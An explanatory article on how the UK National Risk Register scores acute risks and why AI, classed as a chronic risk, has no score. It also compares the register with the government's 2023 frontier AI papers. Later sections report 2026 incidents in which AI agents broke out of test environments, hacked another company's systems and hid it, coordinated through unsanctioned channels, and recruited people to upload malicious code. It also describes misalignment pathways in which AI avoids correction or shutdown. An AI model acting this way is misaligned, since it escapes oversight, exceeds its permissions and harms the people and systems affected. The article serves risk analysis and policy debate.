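# AI in the UK National Risk Register: how risks are scored and why AI has no score

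## How the register scores a risk

The National Risk Register is the UK government's public assessment of the most serious risks facing the country, including pandemics, floods, power cuts, cyber attacks and terrorism. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of other government departments, has published editions since 2008. The latest, *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July 2026. It is for people who plan for emergencies as part of their work, including those in businesses and voluntary organisations. A separate government website gives advice to households.

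The register is based on the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), a classified document that government departments and local emergency planners use. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) was the first edition to share the NSRA's structure and content, leaving out only information that officials judged too sensitive to release. Officials used to wait for a full reassessment before revising risks, but since the UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) they have revised them more often.

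The register scores only acute risks, which are discrete events that may need an emergency response, such as a flood or a cyber attack. A chronic risk is a continuing challenge that erodes the economy, security or way of life, such as climate change. The government classes artificial intelligence as a chronic risk, so AI has no score of its own in the 2023, 2025 or 2026 editions. Debate about the gravest dangers from AI mostly concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside human oversight and people cannot readily regain it. An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

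What a score for any of this would involve is easiest to see from the risks that have one.

### The owner and the scenario

Every risk in the NSRA has an owner, usually the department with day-to-day responsibility for the subject. In its report on progress with national resilience, the UK government (2026) calls this owner the lead government department and makes it responsible for assessing the risk's likelihood and impact.

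After consulting experts inside and outside government, officials choose a representative set of risks rather than trying to include every risk. They do this so that planners can prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services. A danger's absence from the register is therefore weak evidence that the government considers it negligible.

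The owner then describes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible form of the risk, excluding highly unlikely variations. The scenario is a planning tool, not a prediction of what is most likely to happen. The score applies only to this scenario, so it depends a good deal on where the owner draws the line between plausible and highly unlikely.

The impact score for the accidental release of a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory depends heavily on the scenario chosen. In the 2023 scenario, an influenza-type virus escapes from a UK laboratory, but health workers identify the outbreak quickly, antiviral drugs work, and the virus never spreads far enough to cause an epidemic. The UK government gave this an impact of 2 out of 5. A more likely variation, in which an exposed worker reports the accident and recovers without infecting anyone, would be milder still. A leak that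 started a pandemic would be far worse, but the scenario excludes it, so the score does not describe laboratory leaks in general.

### Likelihood

Once the scenario is fixed, officials estimate the percentage chance that it will occur at least once within a set period. This is five years for non-malicious risks, such as storms and accidents, and two years for malicious ones, such as terrorist attacks. The second period is shorter because malicious threats can change much faster, as the UK government explains in *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Officials then convert the percentage to a score from 1 to 5.

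| Likelihood score | Chance within the assessment period | Yearly equivalent, non-malicious (5 years) | Yearly equivalent, malicious (2 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Under 0.04% | Under 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 0.04–0.2% | 0.1–0.5% |
| 3 | 1–5% | 0.2–1.0% | 0.5–2.5% |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1.0–5.6% | 2.5–13.4% |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 5.6% | Over 13.4% |

The government publishes only the first two columns. The other two assume that the chance is the same every year, so a probability *p* over *n* years corresponds to a yearly probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*n*). The government says it uses one scale so that malicious and non-malicious risks can be compared like for like, but at the same percentage, a malicious risk is roughly two and a half times as likely to happen in a given year as a non-malicious one. The top band starts as low as 25% because, the government says, everything in the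 NSRA is relatively unlikely.

For non-malicious risks, departments use data, modelling and expert analysis. Analysts can work from records of past storms and rail accidents, for example. A hostile state or terrorist group may do something it has never done before, so for malicious risks officials judge three things: whether anyone intends to carry out the attack, whether they have the capability, and how vulnerable the target is. The estimate would be lower if a group wanted to attack a nuclear power station but lacked the means, or had the means but found the site too well protected.

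Officials turn these judgements into a single percentage using the "PHIA yardstick", a standard list of phrases that ties words such as "unlikely" to ranges of probability. It is named after the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment. The register contains no formula for weighing intent against capability and vulnerability, so an outsider cannot reproduce the result. The yardstick is also coarse at low probabilities, where fine distinctions matter most. Its lowest phrase, "remote chance", covers 0 to 5%, a range that includes likelihood scores 1, 2 and 3. Analysts need a more exact judgement than that phrase can express to separate a 4% risk from a 0.1% risk.

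### Impact

Impact has seven dimensions. Human welfare covers deaths, injuries, illness and the need for evacuation or shelter. The behavioural dimension covers public outrage and changes in how people act. Essential services include transport, health care, schools, water, energy and telecommunications. The remaining dimensions are economic damage, environmental damage, security (the load on the police, armed forces, borders and courts) and international effects, such as harm to the UK's foreign relations. Officials score each dimension from 0 to 5 for the scope, scale and duration of the harm. They focus on harm within the UK, even when the event happens abroad.

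The register gives example thresholds for three indicators.

| Impact score | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (minor) | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 (limited) | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 (moderate) | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 (significant) | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5 (catastrophic) | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 | Tens of billions |

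(The casualty bands overlap slightly in the original.) The top band for deaths has no upper limit, so an event that killed 1,100 people and one that killed a million would both score 5 on that indicator.

Neither the UK government's 2023 document nor the 2026 guide gives a formula for combining the seven dimension scores into one. The 2023 document says only that they are combined into a single overall score. The 2026 guide says the overall impact is "driven by the most severe consequences" across the seven dimensions. These may describe the same procedure, since taking the highest score is one way of combining scores. But the method can greatly change the result. Suppose a scenario scores 5 for essential services and 1 for each of the other six dimensions. A plain average would be 11 divided by 7, or about 1.6, which looks like a limited risk. If the highest score decides the result, the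 overall score is 5, which is catastrophic.

### Expert challenge and the matrix

Outside experts review the scores before they become final. For the 2022 assessment behind the 2023 register, the government set up review groups for particular themes, such as cyber risks, and for particular kinds of impact. The groups were meant to supply missing information, point out uncertainty and resolve inconsistent scoring between departments. In its Resilience Action Plan, the UK government (2025) describes eight standing panels of academic, technical and scientific experts, each under an independent chair, which it says are intended to challenge groupthink.

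The government plots the results on a grid with five columns for likelihood and five rows for impact. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step multiplies the quantity. A risk with a likelihood score of 3 is about five times as likely as one with a score of 2. The published bands for deaths also rise about fivefold at each step, while those for economic cost rise tenfold. A scenario one step higher on both axes therefore has roughly 25 times as many expected deaths. The distance between two dots barely conveys this difference, though the government draws the boxes larger towards the top right.

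Each score also has a confidence rating, which reflects the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis and outside events that could shift the result. The page for each individual risk shows this rating as lines extending from the dot. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the lines for a digital outage in the 2026 edition run from 1% to over 25% in likelihood, and from moderate to catastrophic in impact. The summary matrix shows the dots without the lines. It also groups some of the most sensitive risks and plots each group's average score, so a dot for "cyber attacks on infrastructure" may stand for several scenarios of quite different severity.

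### Two examples: a pandemic and the loss of water

The 2026 pandemic scenario concerns "disease X", the World Health Organization's name for a future pandemic caused by a pathogen not yet known. The UK government assumes that up to half the population develops symptoms and health and social care face much higher demand for several years. It gives the scenario an impact score of 5 and a likelihood score of 4, which means a 5–25% chance over five years.

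Readers can check the impact score against the published thresholds. Half the UK population is about 34 million people. If the disease killed one in ten thousand of them, about 3,400 people would die, more than three times the threshold for the top band. A dangerous pandemic would realistically kill far more, and the score would still be 5.

One risk in the register is the failure of water infrastructure or the loss of drinking water. In the 2023 scenario, one or more treatment works in a region fail suddenly, the piped supply stops or becomes unsafe even after boiling, and schools, hospitals and prisons struggle until other supplies arrive. This risk is in the bottom row of the 2023 matrix, with an impact of 1, alongside an earthquake in the UK. The Water Report's *Risk register provides odds calculations* (2023) put its likelihood at between 0.2% and 5%. The UK government left it in the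 bottom row in 2025.

In the 2026 matrix, water failure and the pandemic are in the same cell, at impact 5 and likelihood 4. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), by the Business Continuity Institute, a professional body for people who plan for disruption, identifies them as the most severe risks in the new edition.

A move from one end of the impact scale to the other is unusual. The 2025 edition's list of changes includes three revised scores, for attacks on infrastructure, disruption to oil trade routes and African swine fever, and each moved by one step. The government attributes the jump for water to further analysis, which pointed to "much more significant effects on essential services than previously anticipated". The guide now allows for outages lasting weeks or months and for evacuating people to places with a working supply. It does not explain why the likelihood also rose, which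 it must have done by at least one band.

The episode suggests that the worst dimension drives the overall result, since essential services are the only dimension the government mentions in its explanation. It also shows how wrong a published score can be. The government attributes the new impact score to better analysis, not to any sudden decay of the water network, so planners who relied on the 2023 or 2025 matrix were using an impact score four steps below the government's current one.

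### Criticisms of the method and the government's changes

A House of Lords select committee objected to the secrecy around the NSRA and to its short time horizon in *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), well before the water revision. The Royal Academy of Engineering reviewed the method for the government and urged it to use a range of scenarios instead of one and to pay more attention to how one failure sets off another.

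In 2023, the UK government described the most substantial review of the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) since the assessment began. It lengthened the assessment period for non-malicious risks to five years and kept it at two years for malicious ones. It added a measure of damage to the government's own ability to deliver services, a lesson from Covid-19, and released far more of the classified material than before. It also removed chronic risks from the NSRA, so the register lost the entries on climate change and antimicrobial resistance that it had in 2020. The government's reason was that emergency planners would find a list of discrete events easier to use. It did not publish its separate assessment of chronic risks until July 2025.

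The Covid-19 Inquiry's Module 1 report, published in July 2024, found that planners had relied too heavily on a single scenario, an influenza pandemic, and had therefore prepared too narrowly. The Inquiry recommended that the government move away from single reasonable worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range, including how risks combine and whom they would hurt most.

The government had already begun to fix some of these problems. The 2023 edition replaced the influenza scenario with a more generic pandemic, and the UK government reports that its approach now covers all five routes by which a disease can spread. One of the new expert panels focuses on vulnerable people. But the government has only partly addressed the Inquiry's central point. Risk owners now consider more variations, and some risks have several scored scenarios, but the reasonable worst case remains the basic unit of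 the register, and each plotted scenario still appears as one dot.

That limits how well the matrix can represent emergencies that happen together. In *Are we ready?* (2026), published in November, the House of Lords National Resilience Committee complains that current resilience plans deal with one crisis at a time and neglect a "polycrisis", in which several happen at once or one cascades into another. In March, Dan Jarvis, as a Cabinet Office minister, had told Parliament in a written answer, *National Security* (2026), that policy makers are encouraged to look for linked and compound risks at every update. The scoring can cover some knock-on effects. A national power cut that brings down water and telecommunications is a single scenario, and the damage to those services counts towards its impact. But a power cut in the middle of a pandemic appears as two dots in different parts of the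 matrix, and no score measures the harm of having both at once.

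## What the register says about AI and why it gives no score

In all three editions, the government treats AI as a pressure that can make other emergencies more likely or more severe, rather than an emergency in itself.

### The AI passages in each edition

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) mentions AI only in the foreword, two sentences in the pages on chronic risks, and a short box. The government wrote that advances in AI had implications "spanning chronic and acute risks". Its two examples were a rise in harmful misinformation and disinformation, and a loss of economic competitiveness if the country handled AI badly. Neither is a sudden event that calls for an emergency response, so the government gave no example of an acute AI risk.

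The box on AI appears beside others on climate change, antimicrobial resistance and organised crime. Those three give figures for harm already under way, such as 7,600 deaths a year in the UK from treatment-resistant infections. The AI box has no such figures. In it, the government acknowledged uncertainty about AI's "transformative impact" and described its policy response, including the first global summit on AI safety, which the UK was about to host, and a plan for a central team to identify and monitor AI risks.

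The 2025 edition of the register calls the challenges from AI a chronic risk, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to an MP (Jarvis, 2026). In July 2025, the government published its first detailed assessment of chronic risks, which included AI.

The UK government's guide to the 2026 edition again lists "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as a chronic risk. According to the guide, risk owners must provide evidence at every update of the NSRA and the register of how chronic risks, such as AI, climate change and reliance on global supply chains, show up in acute events, interact with them and make them worse. In principle, AI could therefore affect the score of any of the 95 risks in the 2026 edition. But the guide doesn't show how much AI changed any particular score, so readers cannot tell whether risk owners found a large effect or a negligible one.

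### The Chronic Risks Analysis

The UK government gives its reason for not scoring AI in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, which the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science produced together. The analysis covers 26 risks under seven themes. It argues that chronic risks are systemic and enduring, which makes "traditional, probabilistic impact assessments less effective".

The argument is sound for many of these harms. Biased decisions and job losses are already happening and vary by degree, so the chance that they will happen at least once is of little use, although it would be useful for a single incident at a specific time and place.

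Instead of scoring the risks, officials gathered published evidence on each one and had academics and other departments challenge it. They then generated ideas about how each risk might develop, using existing government scenarios or, where there were none, holding workshops. Finally, they mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another. Each entry therefore has a summary of current evidence, examples of vulnerabilities and countermeasures, possible futures and a diagram of connections to other risks.

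The government encourages organisations to do similar exercises. It suggests picking several chronic risks, perhaps at random, writing short scenarios in which they interact, and tracing the consequences over periods of up to 20 years. In its example, criminals use ransomware designed by AI, firms try to hire more cyber defenders, and a shortage of skilled people leaves many firms vulnerable. An exercise like this can reveal a weakness in a plan without anyone having to estimate how likely the scenario is, but planners cannot use it to decide whether to spend money on AI or on floods.

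The AI entry is four pages long and focuses on frontier AI. The current harms it lists include biased outputs, deliberately corrupted training data, disinformation, fraud and child sexual abuse material. It also covers how automation affects employment and tax revenue. Officials expect that easier access to AI, especially to open-source models, could make less sophisticated attackers more capable. They also raise the possibility of an AI arms race that would make international agreement harder.

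The diagram at the end of the entry connects AI to seven other risks. Five are chronic: organised crime, fraud, disinformation, harm to vulnerable people and the dominance of large technology companies. The other two are acute: cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks. According to the note on CBRN attacks, people may use frontier AI to design bioweapons.

The entry does not mention loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes. The closest it comes is a remark in the definition that rapid advances may outpace safety measures. The harms it describes come from misuse, flawed data or economic change. Much of the evidence also dates from 2023, before AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) were in wide use. The government calls the analysis a snapshot and plans a new one before the end of the current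 Parliament.

### How AI can change the score of another risk

The guide's only worked example of AI's effect on an acute risk is cyber attack. The government explains that AI can automate the launch of attacks, which makes them faster and more efficient and lowers the barrier to entry. The lower barrier raises attackers' capability, though not necessarily their intent.

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, makes a similar distinction in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026). It considers AI unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

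A small change in AI capability can raise a likelihood score even when a much larger one would then leave it unchanged. Multiplying intent, capability and vulnerability shows how this might happen, though officials may weigh the three differently. Suppose that over two years there is a 50% chance that some group wants to carry out a particular attack, a 10% chance that such a group has the skill, and a 60% chance that the target is vulnerable to it. The product is 3%, which gives a likelihood score of 3. If AI doubles the chance that the group has the skill, to 20%, the product becomes 6% and the score rises to 4. If AI then quadruples that chance, to 80%, the product becomes 24% and the score stays at 4.

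AI can increase vulnerability by helping attackers find old weaknesses in software, or reduce it by helping defenders find and repair them first. The net effect on likelihood depends on which side acts faster. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a statement to Parliament by the minister for AI, reported that two government pilots had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 departments.

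The published scores offer little evidence of whether AI has made a difference. On the summary matrix, the group of cyber attacks has an impact of 3 and a likelihood of 4 in 2026, the same as in 2023. AI could have made a difference without changing these scores, because a likelihood of 4 covers anything from 5% to 25% and the group's dot is an average of several scenarios.

The 2026 edition has new entries on digital risks. Defence Online (2026), a trade publication, presented the edition as a response to AI accelerating the sophistication and spread of cyber attacks. The government's explanations are more specific and mostly concern other causes. It added an entry on cyber attacks against water infrastructure because of reported attacks on the sector. The new entry on "digital resilience failure" draws on lessons from the global IT outage of July 2024. The government linked two new entries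 on data infrastructure, one for a cyber attack and one for other disruption, to the country's reliance on vulnerable technology. In its account of the 2026 changes, it does not attribute any revised score to AI.

Later warnings could change this at the next update. In November, the head of the NCSC said that the UK faced AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years, according to the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026). Two years is also the register's assessment period for malicious risks. The warning is hard to reconcile with an estimate that leaves AI out, although it does not by itself imply a likelihood of 5, since an AI-powered attack could fail or do far less damage than the reasonable worst case.

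The same reasoning applies to biological attacks. A group that wants to make a pathogen but lacks the expertise has intent without capability. An AI system that supplied the expertise would raise the likelihood of an attack that the register already scores. The register's method can therefore account for misuse of AI, though readers cannot see how much AI adds to the score. It cannot account for loss of control in this way, because there is no human attacker whose capability AI might increase.

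### The technology department's AI risk register

The government does assess loss of control, but in an unpublished document. Jarvis told Parliament in February 2026 that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept an AI risk register covering "the full spectrum of AI risks that could impact the UK". The risks span national security, defence, the economy and society, and include loss-of-control scenarios.

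Little else about the AI risk register is public. Jarvis did not say how many scenarios it contains, how severe they are, or whether officials score them on the National Risk Register's scales. The central team that the government promised in 2023 had a similar purpose, so the document may have grown out of that plan. A week after Jarvis's answer, Narayan, then a junior minister at the department, replied to a broader question about its assessment of advanced AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), the published reply, describes the work of the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, but does not mention the AI risk register.

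A different department may now be responsible for the document. Narayan now makes his statements on AI from the Cabinet Office, and the government's October announcement on AI incidents lists the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport as a partner but does not mention the old technology department.

An unpublished register can inform ministers and civil servants, but not the hospital trusts, water companies and voluntary groups that are among the intended readers of the National Risk Register. Outside experts also cannot test the assumptions in an unpublished register, as they might have tested the low score for water failure.

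### The dispute over an entry for loss of control

Jarvis was answering Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, who had asked whether the next edition would include loss-of-control scenarios. The question appears on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary business. Jarvis did not answer yes or no. He said the government kept all the risks under review so that it had the most appropriate scenarios for emergency planning, and he pointed to the places where it already covered AI. The next edition came out in July with AI still in the chronic category.

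Two months later the government described events that seemed much more acute. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that over the summer AI agents had taken consequential actions their operators did not intend. OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute had each reported incidents. In one, an agent exploited a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. In another, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through channels they were not meant to have. Some agents tried to get people to act for them, for example by uploading malicious code to the internet.

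*AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), describes the OpenAI case. During an internal evaluation, agents got out of their test environment and onto the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a machine-learning company, and tried to hide what they had done.

These incidents were not a full loss of control, because people regained control. The AI Security Institute, for instance, stopped all relevant activity once it detected its own incident. All of the incidents arose in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately lowered. Some test environments were misconfigured, some tasks were impossible, and some models had been told they were in a simulation and kept acting as if they were after they reached the real internet. Narayan said that existing security measures and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented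 the incidents. He also said that the affected organisations had all met the cyber security standards of their jurisdictions, which suggests that meeting them was not enough.

The government responded much as it would to an acute risk. It committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build the capability to respond to incidents involving AI agents. In October, Narayan announced work on a plan for what government should do when agents cause serious harm. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) explains that the plan is separate because a major incident of this kind could unfold faster and spread wider than the incidents governments are designed to handle.

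The best argument for giving AI an entry in the register is that the government is now building an emergency response for it, and the need for such a response is part of what makes a risk acute. Officials could score a particular AI emergency and still leave AI as a whole in the Chronic Risks Analysis. Climate change is a chronic risk too, and the register has scores for the floods and heatwaves that it makes worse.

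The reasonable worst case in such an entry could be less severe than human extinction. For example, AI agents might escape from a developer's systems, disrupt hospitals or payment networks and take several days to contain. The register already allows separate scenarios for versions of a risk that differ greatly in impact, such as national and regional power cuts, so a severe AI scenario and a milder one could each have a score.

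One argument against an entry is the shortage of data. Storms and rail accidents have long records, while the public record of escaped AI agents consists largely of a few incidents from one summer, in conditions that may not resemble ordinary use. Any percentage would rest mostly on judgement. But officials already score some events with no close precedent, including a nuclear miscalculation between other countries, and the register has confidence ratings for estimates with weak evidence. A low likelihood would not rule out an entry either, since the 2023 register included a civil nuclear accident with a likelihood of 1, the lowest score.

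It is less clear which of the register's two methods would apply. An agent that exceeds its instructions is not a terrorist or a hostile state, so loss of control might count as a non-malicious risk, which would be assessed over five years. That is a long time in AI. Narayan cited AI Security Institute tests in which the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. If that pace continued, the length would grow about 28-fold in two years and about 4,000-fold in five. Task length does not measure danger, but officials would be estimating the behaviour of systems very different from any they had tested. The two-year period used for malicious risks would suit AI better, and the method used for those risks might too. Analysts could replace the usual questions about an attacker with questions about how prone a system is to exceed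 its instructions, what it can do and how well its operators can contain it.

Another objection is that a representative set of risks does not need an entry for every cause. A hospital without working computers faces many of the same problems whether the cause is a criminal, a faulty update or a runaway AI agent. This is largely true for the hospital, but a runaway agent is harder to stop than a faulty update because it can copy itself to new machines and hide from investigators. The Cabinet Office's warning about speed and spread is another reason not to rely on plans for other kinds of digital failure.

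On balance, the arguments against an entry better support giving AI a score with a wide range of uncertainty than giving it no score. The government's stated objection to probabilities concerns slow and continuous harms, and an AI agent escaping is not that kind of harm. The timing may partly explain the lack of a score, since the 2026 edition came out before ministers had described the summer's incidents to Parliament.

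Better data would make a score easier to defend. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* identified ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety, including no definition of acceptable harm and no mandatory incident reporting. Its summary does not mention the National Risk Register, but both gaps are relevant to it. Without compulsory reports, officials estimating a likelihood must rely heavily on incidents that developers choose to disclose. The government is considering how organisations might report serious AI incidents and near misses under the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was before the House of Lords in October.

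## How the government's 2023 papers on frontier AI differ from the register

Less than three months after the 2023 register came out, the government published *Frontier AI*, a much fuller account of what might go wrong with AI. It is a discussion paper, dated 25 October 2023, for the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park the following week. Eight outside experts commented on the paper, including Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Prize winner who has warned of catastrophe from AI, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who is sceptical of such warnings. The paper does not represent their views or government policy.

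Two annexes came out in 2023, one on longer-term risks and one on security risks to 2025. The government added a third, a set of scenarios for 2030, in April 2025. Neither the main paper nor any of its three annexes scores a harm for likelihood and impact as the register does.

### The main paper: societal harms, misuse and loss of control

The chapter on risk starts with conditions that could make many different harms worse. Developers could not explain how their models worked, and users could often get round the safeguards. Companies also had too little reason to invest in safety because much of the harm would fall on other people, a problem the government compared to carbon emissions.

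On societal harms, the government covered false information, disruption to jobs, and bias. It called the risk to the information environment significant and the effects on work uncertain, and said AI systems were already producing biased outputs. It did not estimate how many people these problems would harm.

The section on misuse is a little more definite. The government considered it almost certain that frontier AI would keep making attacks easier for less skilled people, and likely that it would make existing cyber risks significantly worse. It would not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more. On biological and chemical weapons, it reported that experts disagreed about the size of the risk. The effect of existing systems was still limited, and studies had not yet established whether a chatbot gave a would-be attacker more help than a web search.

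The UK government describes two ways that loss of control could happen. In the first, organisations hand over more and more decisions to AI because it is cheaper or more effective than people. The economy comes to depend on these systems, and taking back control becomes too costly, although nobody intended this outcome. In the second, an AI system acts to increase its own influence. It would need a tendency to do this, either because someone instructed it to or because it had acquired an unintended goal that more influence would help it achieve. It would also need to be capable enough to overcome people's countermeasures.

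In 2023, officials saw only early signs of such capabilities. For example, some chatbots quickly won users' trust, and models could keep up a lie in simple games of deception. Officials judged that these abilities did not yet pose significant risks. They reported that many experts thought loss of control very unlikely, while many others considered it a real possibility that could be permanent and catastrophic. To cause a catastrophe, AI would need some control over systems such as weapons or finance. The government called this risk "hypothetical and hotly disputed". In summer 2026, AI agents broke out of test environments, which made the early steps towards loss of control less hypothetical, though people regained control each time.

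The paper gives numerical probabilities only for when human-level AI might arrive. In some surveys, the median machine learning researcher gave it more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2035. This forecast does not cover how likely such a system would be to cause harm.

### Annex A: an existential threat that officials could not rule out

The Government Office for Science consulted more than 50 experts for *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). The paper found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI if people misused it or failed to align or control it. It added that many experts considered this very unlikely and saw few plausible ways it could happen.

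This claim is weak because it is consistent with any probability of extinction above zero, whether one in a million or one in five.

Annex A has three pathways to catastrophe:

- **Misalignment.** A system that improves itself and acts in the physical world without oversight pursues its goals in a way that harms people. It must also be able to avoid correction or being switched off.
- **Single point of failure.** One company gains such a technical lead that its model controls several key systems, or is the basis for the models that do. Those systems then fail in unexpected ways.
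- **Overreliance.** People give AI more control over critical systems until they depend irreversibly on technology they don't fully understand. When it fails, they cannot contain the damage.

Only the first pathway requires an AI system that resists its operators. The other two could begin with ordinary commercial decisions. In all three, the system must have or gain control over something with large effects, and people's attempts to limit the damage must fail.

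The annex has no likelihood or impact rating for any of the pathways. Its numbers, like those in the main paper, are estimates of when human-level AI might arrive. In surveys from 2011 to 2022, the date by which respondents saw a 50% chance of it ranged from 2040 to 2068. The experts GO-Science consulted gave dates from 2025 to 2070, and some said never. GO-Science described quantitative forecasting as a limited tool that can draw on too narrow a group of experts and miss the effects of regulation, public attitudes or combinations of AI systems.

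### Annex B: judgements in words of probability

*Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* is the closest of the four papers to the register in method. Officials used intelligence assessments as well as published research. They looked about 18 months ahead, left out military uses, and used a probability yardstick to express many of their judgements. For example, "highly unlikely" means 10–20%, "unlikely" means 25–35%, and "almost certain" means 95–100%.

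These words can mislead a reader who comes to them from the register. Officials judged it unlikely that generative AI would fully automate computer hacking by 2025. A chance of 25–35% falls in the register's top band for likelihood, so an event that is "unlikely" in Annex B could score 5 out of 5 in the register. (Automated hacking would not be an entry by itself, since someone would still have to use it to cause an emergency.)

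In 2023, officials thought it unlikely that progress would slow before 2025, and it did not slow. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites tests by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. In these tests, the length of software task that models could complete about half the time rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase.

Officials also judged it highly unlikely that open-source models would overtake the best commercial ones by 2025. They were right, though the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many people in January 2025 with a model trained for a fraction of what its Western competitors spent. In 2026, GO-Science still treated open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as behind the frontier.

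The judgement on hacking also held, but a case reported in November 2025 came close to contradicting it. Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to do 80–90% of the work in an espionage campaign, with people stepping in for a few important decisions.

Other judgements are harder to assess. Officials expected risks to politics and society to become as significant as digital risks, but did not say how to measure this. They were almost certain that unanticipated threats would emerge, which could hardly turn out to be false. The record is therefore modest evidence that officials can make useful short-term judgements about AI. It offers little evidence about loss of control, because Annex B contains no judgement on it.

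### Annex C: scenarios with scores that do not measure risk

GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), which became Annex C, uses numbers from 1 to 5 to describe conditions in five imagined futures. These numbers look like the register's scores but mean something different.

| Condition in 2030 | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | AI Disappoints |
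|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

A 5 for capability means AI is very capable, and a 5 for safety means safety measures work well. Neither score measures how likely the scenario is or how much harm it would do. In the "Knife Edge" scenario, a company releases what seems to be human-level AI, and safety scores 4 out of 5. Yet GO-Science considered this the scenario with the most potential to end in catastrophe.

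GO-Science chose the five scenarios by elimination. It took two extreme outcomes for each of the five conditions, which gave 32 combinations, and removed those that seemed implausible or incoherent. Experts then voted on the remaining 13, and GO-Science kept five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting". The vote was a way to choose a useful set, so it is not evidence that these five are the most probable.

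GO-Science came closest to rating likelihood when it described its "wildcards", radical events that planners can use to test their policies, as possible but not likely by 2030. One wildcard is a superintelligence, an AI that improves itself until it outperforms every human at every task. GO-Science also asked 32 members of the public how plausible they found the scenarios. They were divided on "Knife Edge" and preferred "AI Disappoints", in which progress is slow.

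### Differences of purpose and differences of judgement

| | The register | The 2023 papers and later annex |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Two years for malicious risks, five for others | To 2025 in Annex B; scenarios to 2030 in Annexes A and C; no fixed end date in the main paper |
| Scenario | Usually one reasonable worst case for each risk | Several possible futures, including unlikely shocks |
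| Numbers | Scores from 1 to 5 for likelihood and impact | Percentages for the arrival of human-level AI; yardstick phrases in Annex B |
| Extinction | No separate category; the top band is any event with over 1,000 deaths | A possibility that officials could not rule out |
| Official standing | The government's public assessment of risk | Material for discussion, not government policy |

Much of the difference comes from the documents' purposes. Emergency planners decide what to buy and whom to train over the next few years, and a shared scenario lets a hospital and a police force prepare for the same event. People at a summit were deciding which dangers deserved research and international attention, so a disputed possibility was worth discussing even if nobody could put a number on it. The disclaimer about policy also allowed officials to set out conflicting expert views without choosing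 between them.

Annex C gives no probabilities for a similar reason. GO-Science wrote the scenarios as if the government would introduce no new AI policy before 2030, so that departments could test their own ideas against them, but it considered that assumption implausible. A percentage for one of these scenarios would therefore be the chance of a future based on an assumption that GO-Science itself doubted.

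The documents' different purposes partly explain why they differ on extinction, since no emergency plan can help after everyone is dead. But the pathways in Annex A could also lead to smaller disasters. If one company's model ran parts of the health service and the banking system and then failed, hospitals and banks would need the kind of plans the register exists to support.

The decision to treat AI only as a chronic risk is a difference of judgement. The version of loss of control in which people gradually hand over decisions fits that category well, but the version in which a system acts against its operators could begin on a particular day and require an immediate response. The government described both versions in October 2023 but gave the register no entry for either. These positions are compatible, since officials could have thought the second version possible but too unlikely to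 be a reasonable worst case, though the government has never published such a judgement.

The documents also differ on when it is worth putting a number on a risk. In its 2026 update, GO-Science distinguished risk from deep uncertainty, which it said nobody can resolve by calculating probabilities. This caution is sensible for the state of AI in 2030, but less persuasive for the register's two-year period for malicious risks, which is close to the 18 months that officials covered in Annex B.

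### The official view since 2023

Official warnings have become stronger but still do not include probabilities. In his annual speech on threats in October 2025, Sir Ken McCallum, head of the domestic security service MI5, raised the possibility that autonomous AI systems might evade human control, but did not say how likely this was. He said that he was not forecasting a Hollywood film and that AI might never intend harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm.

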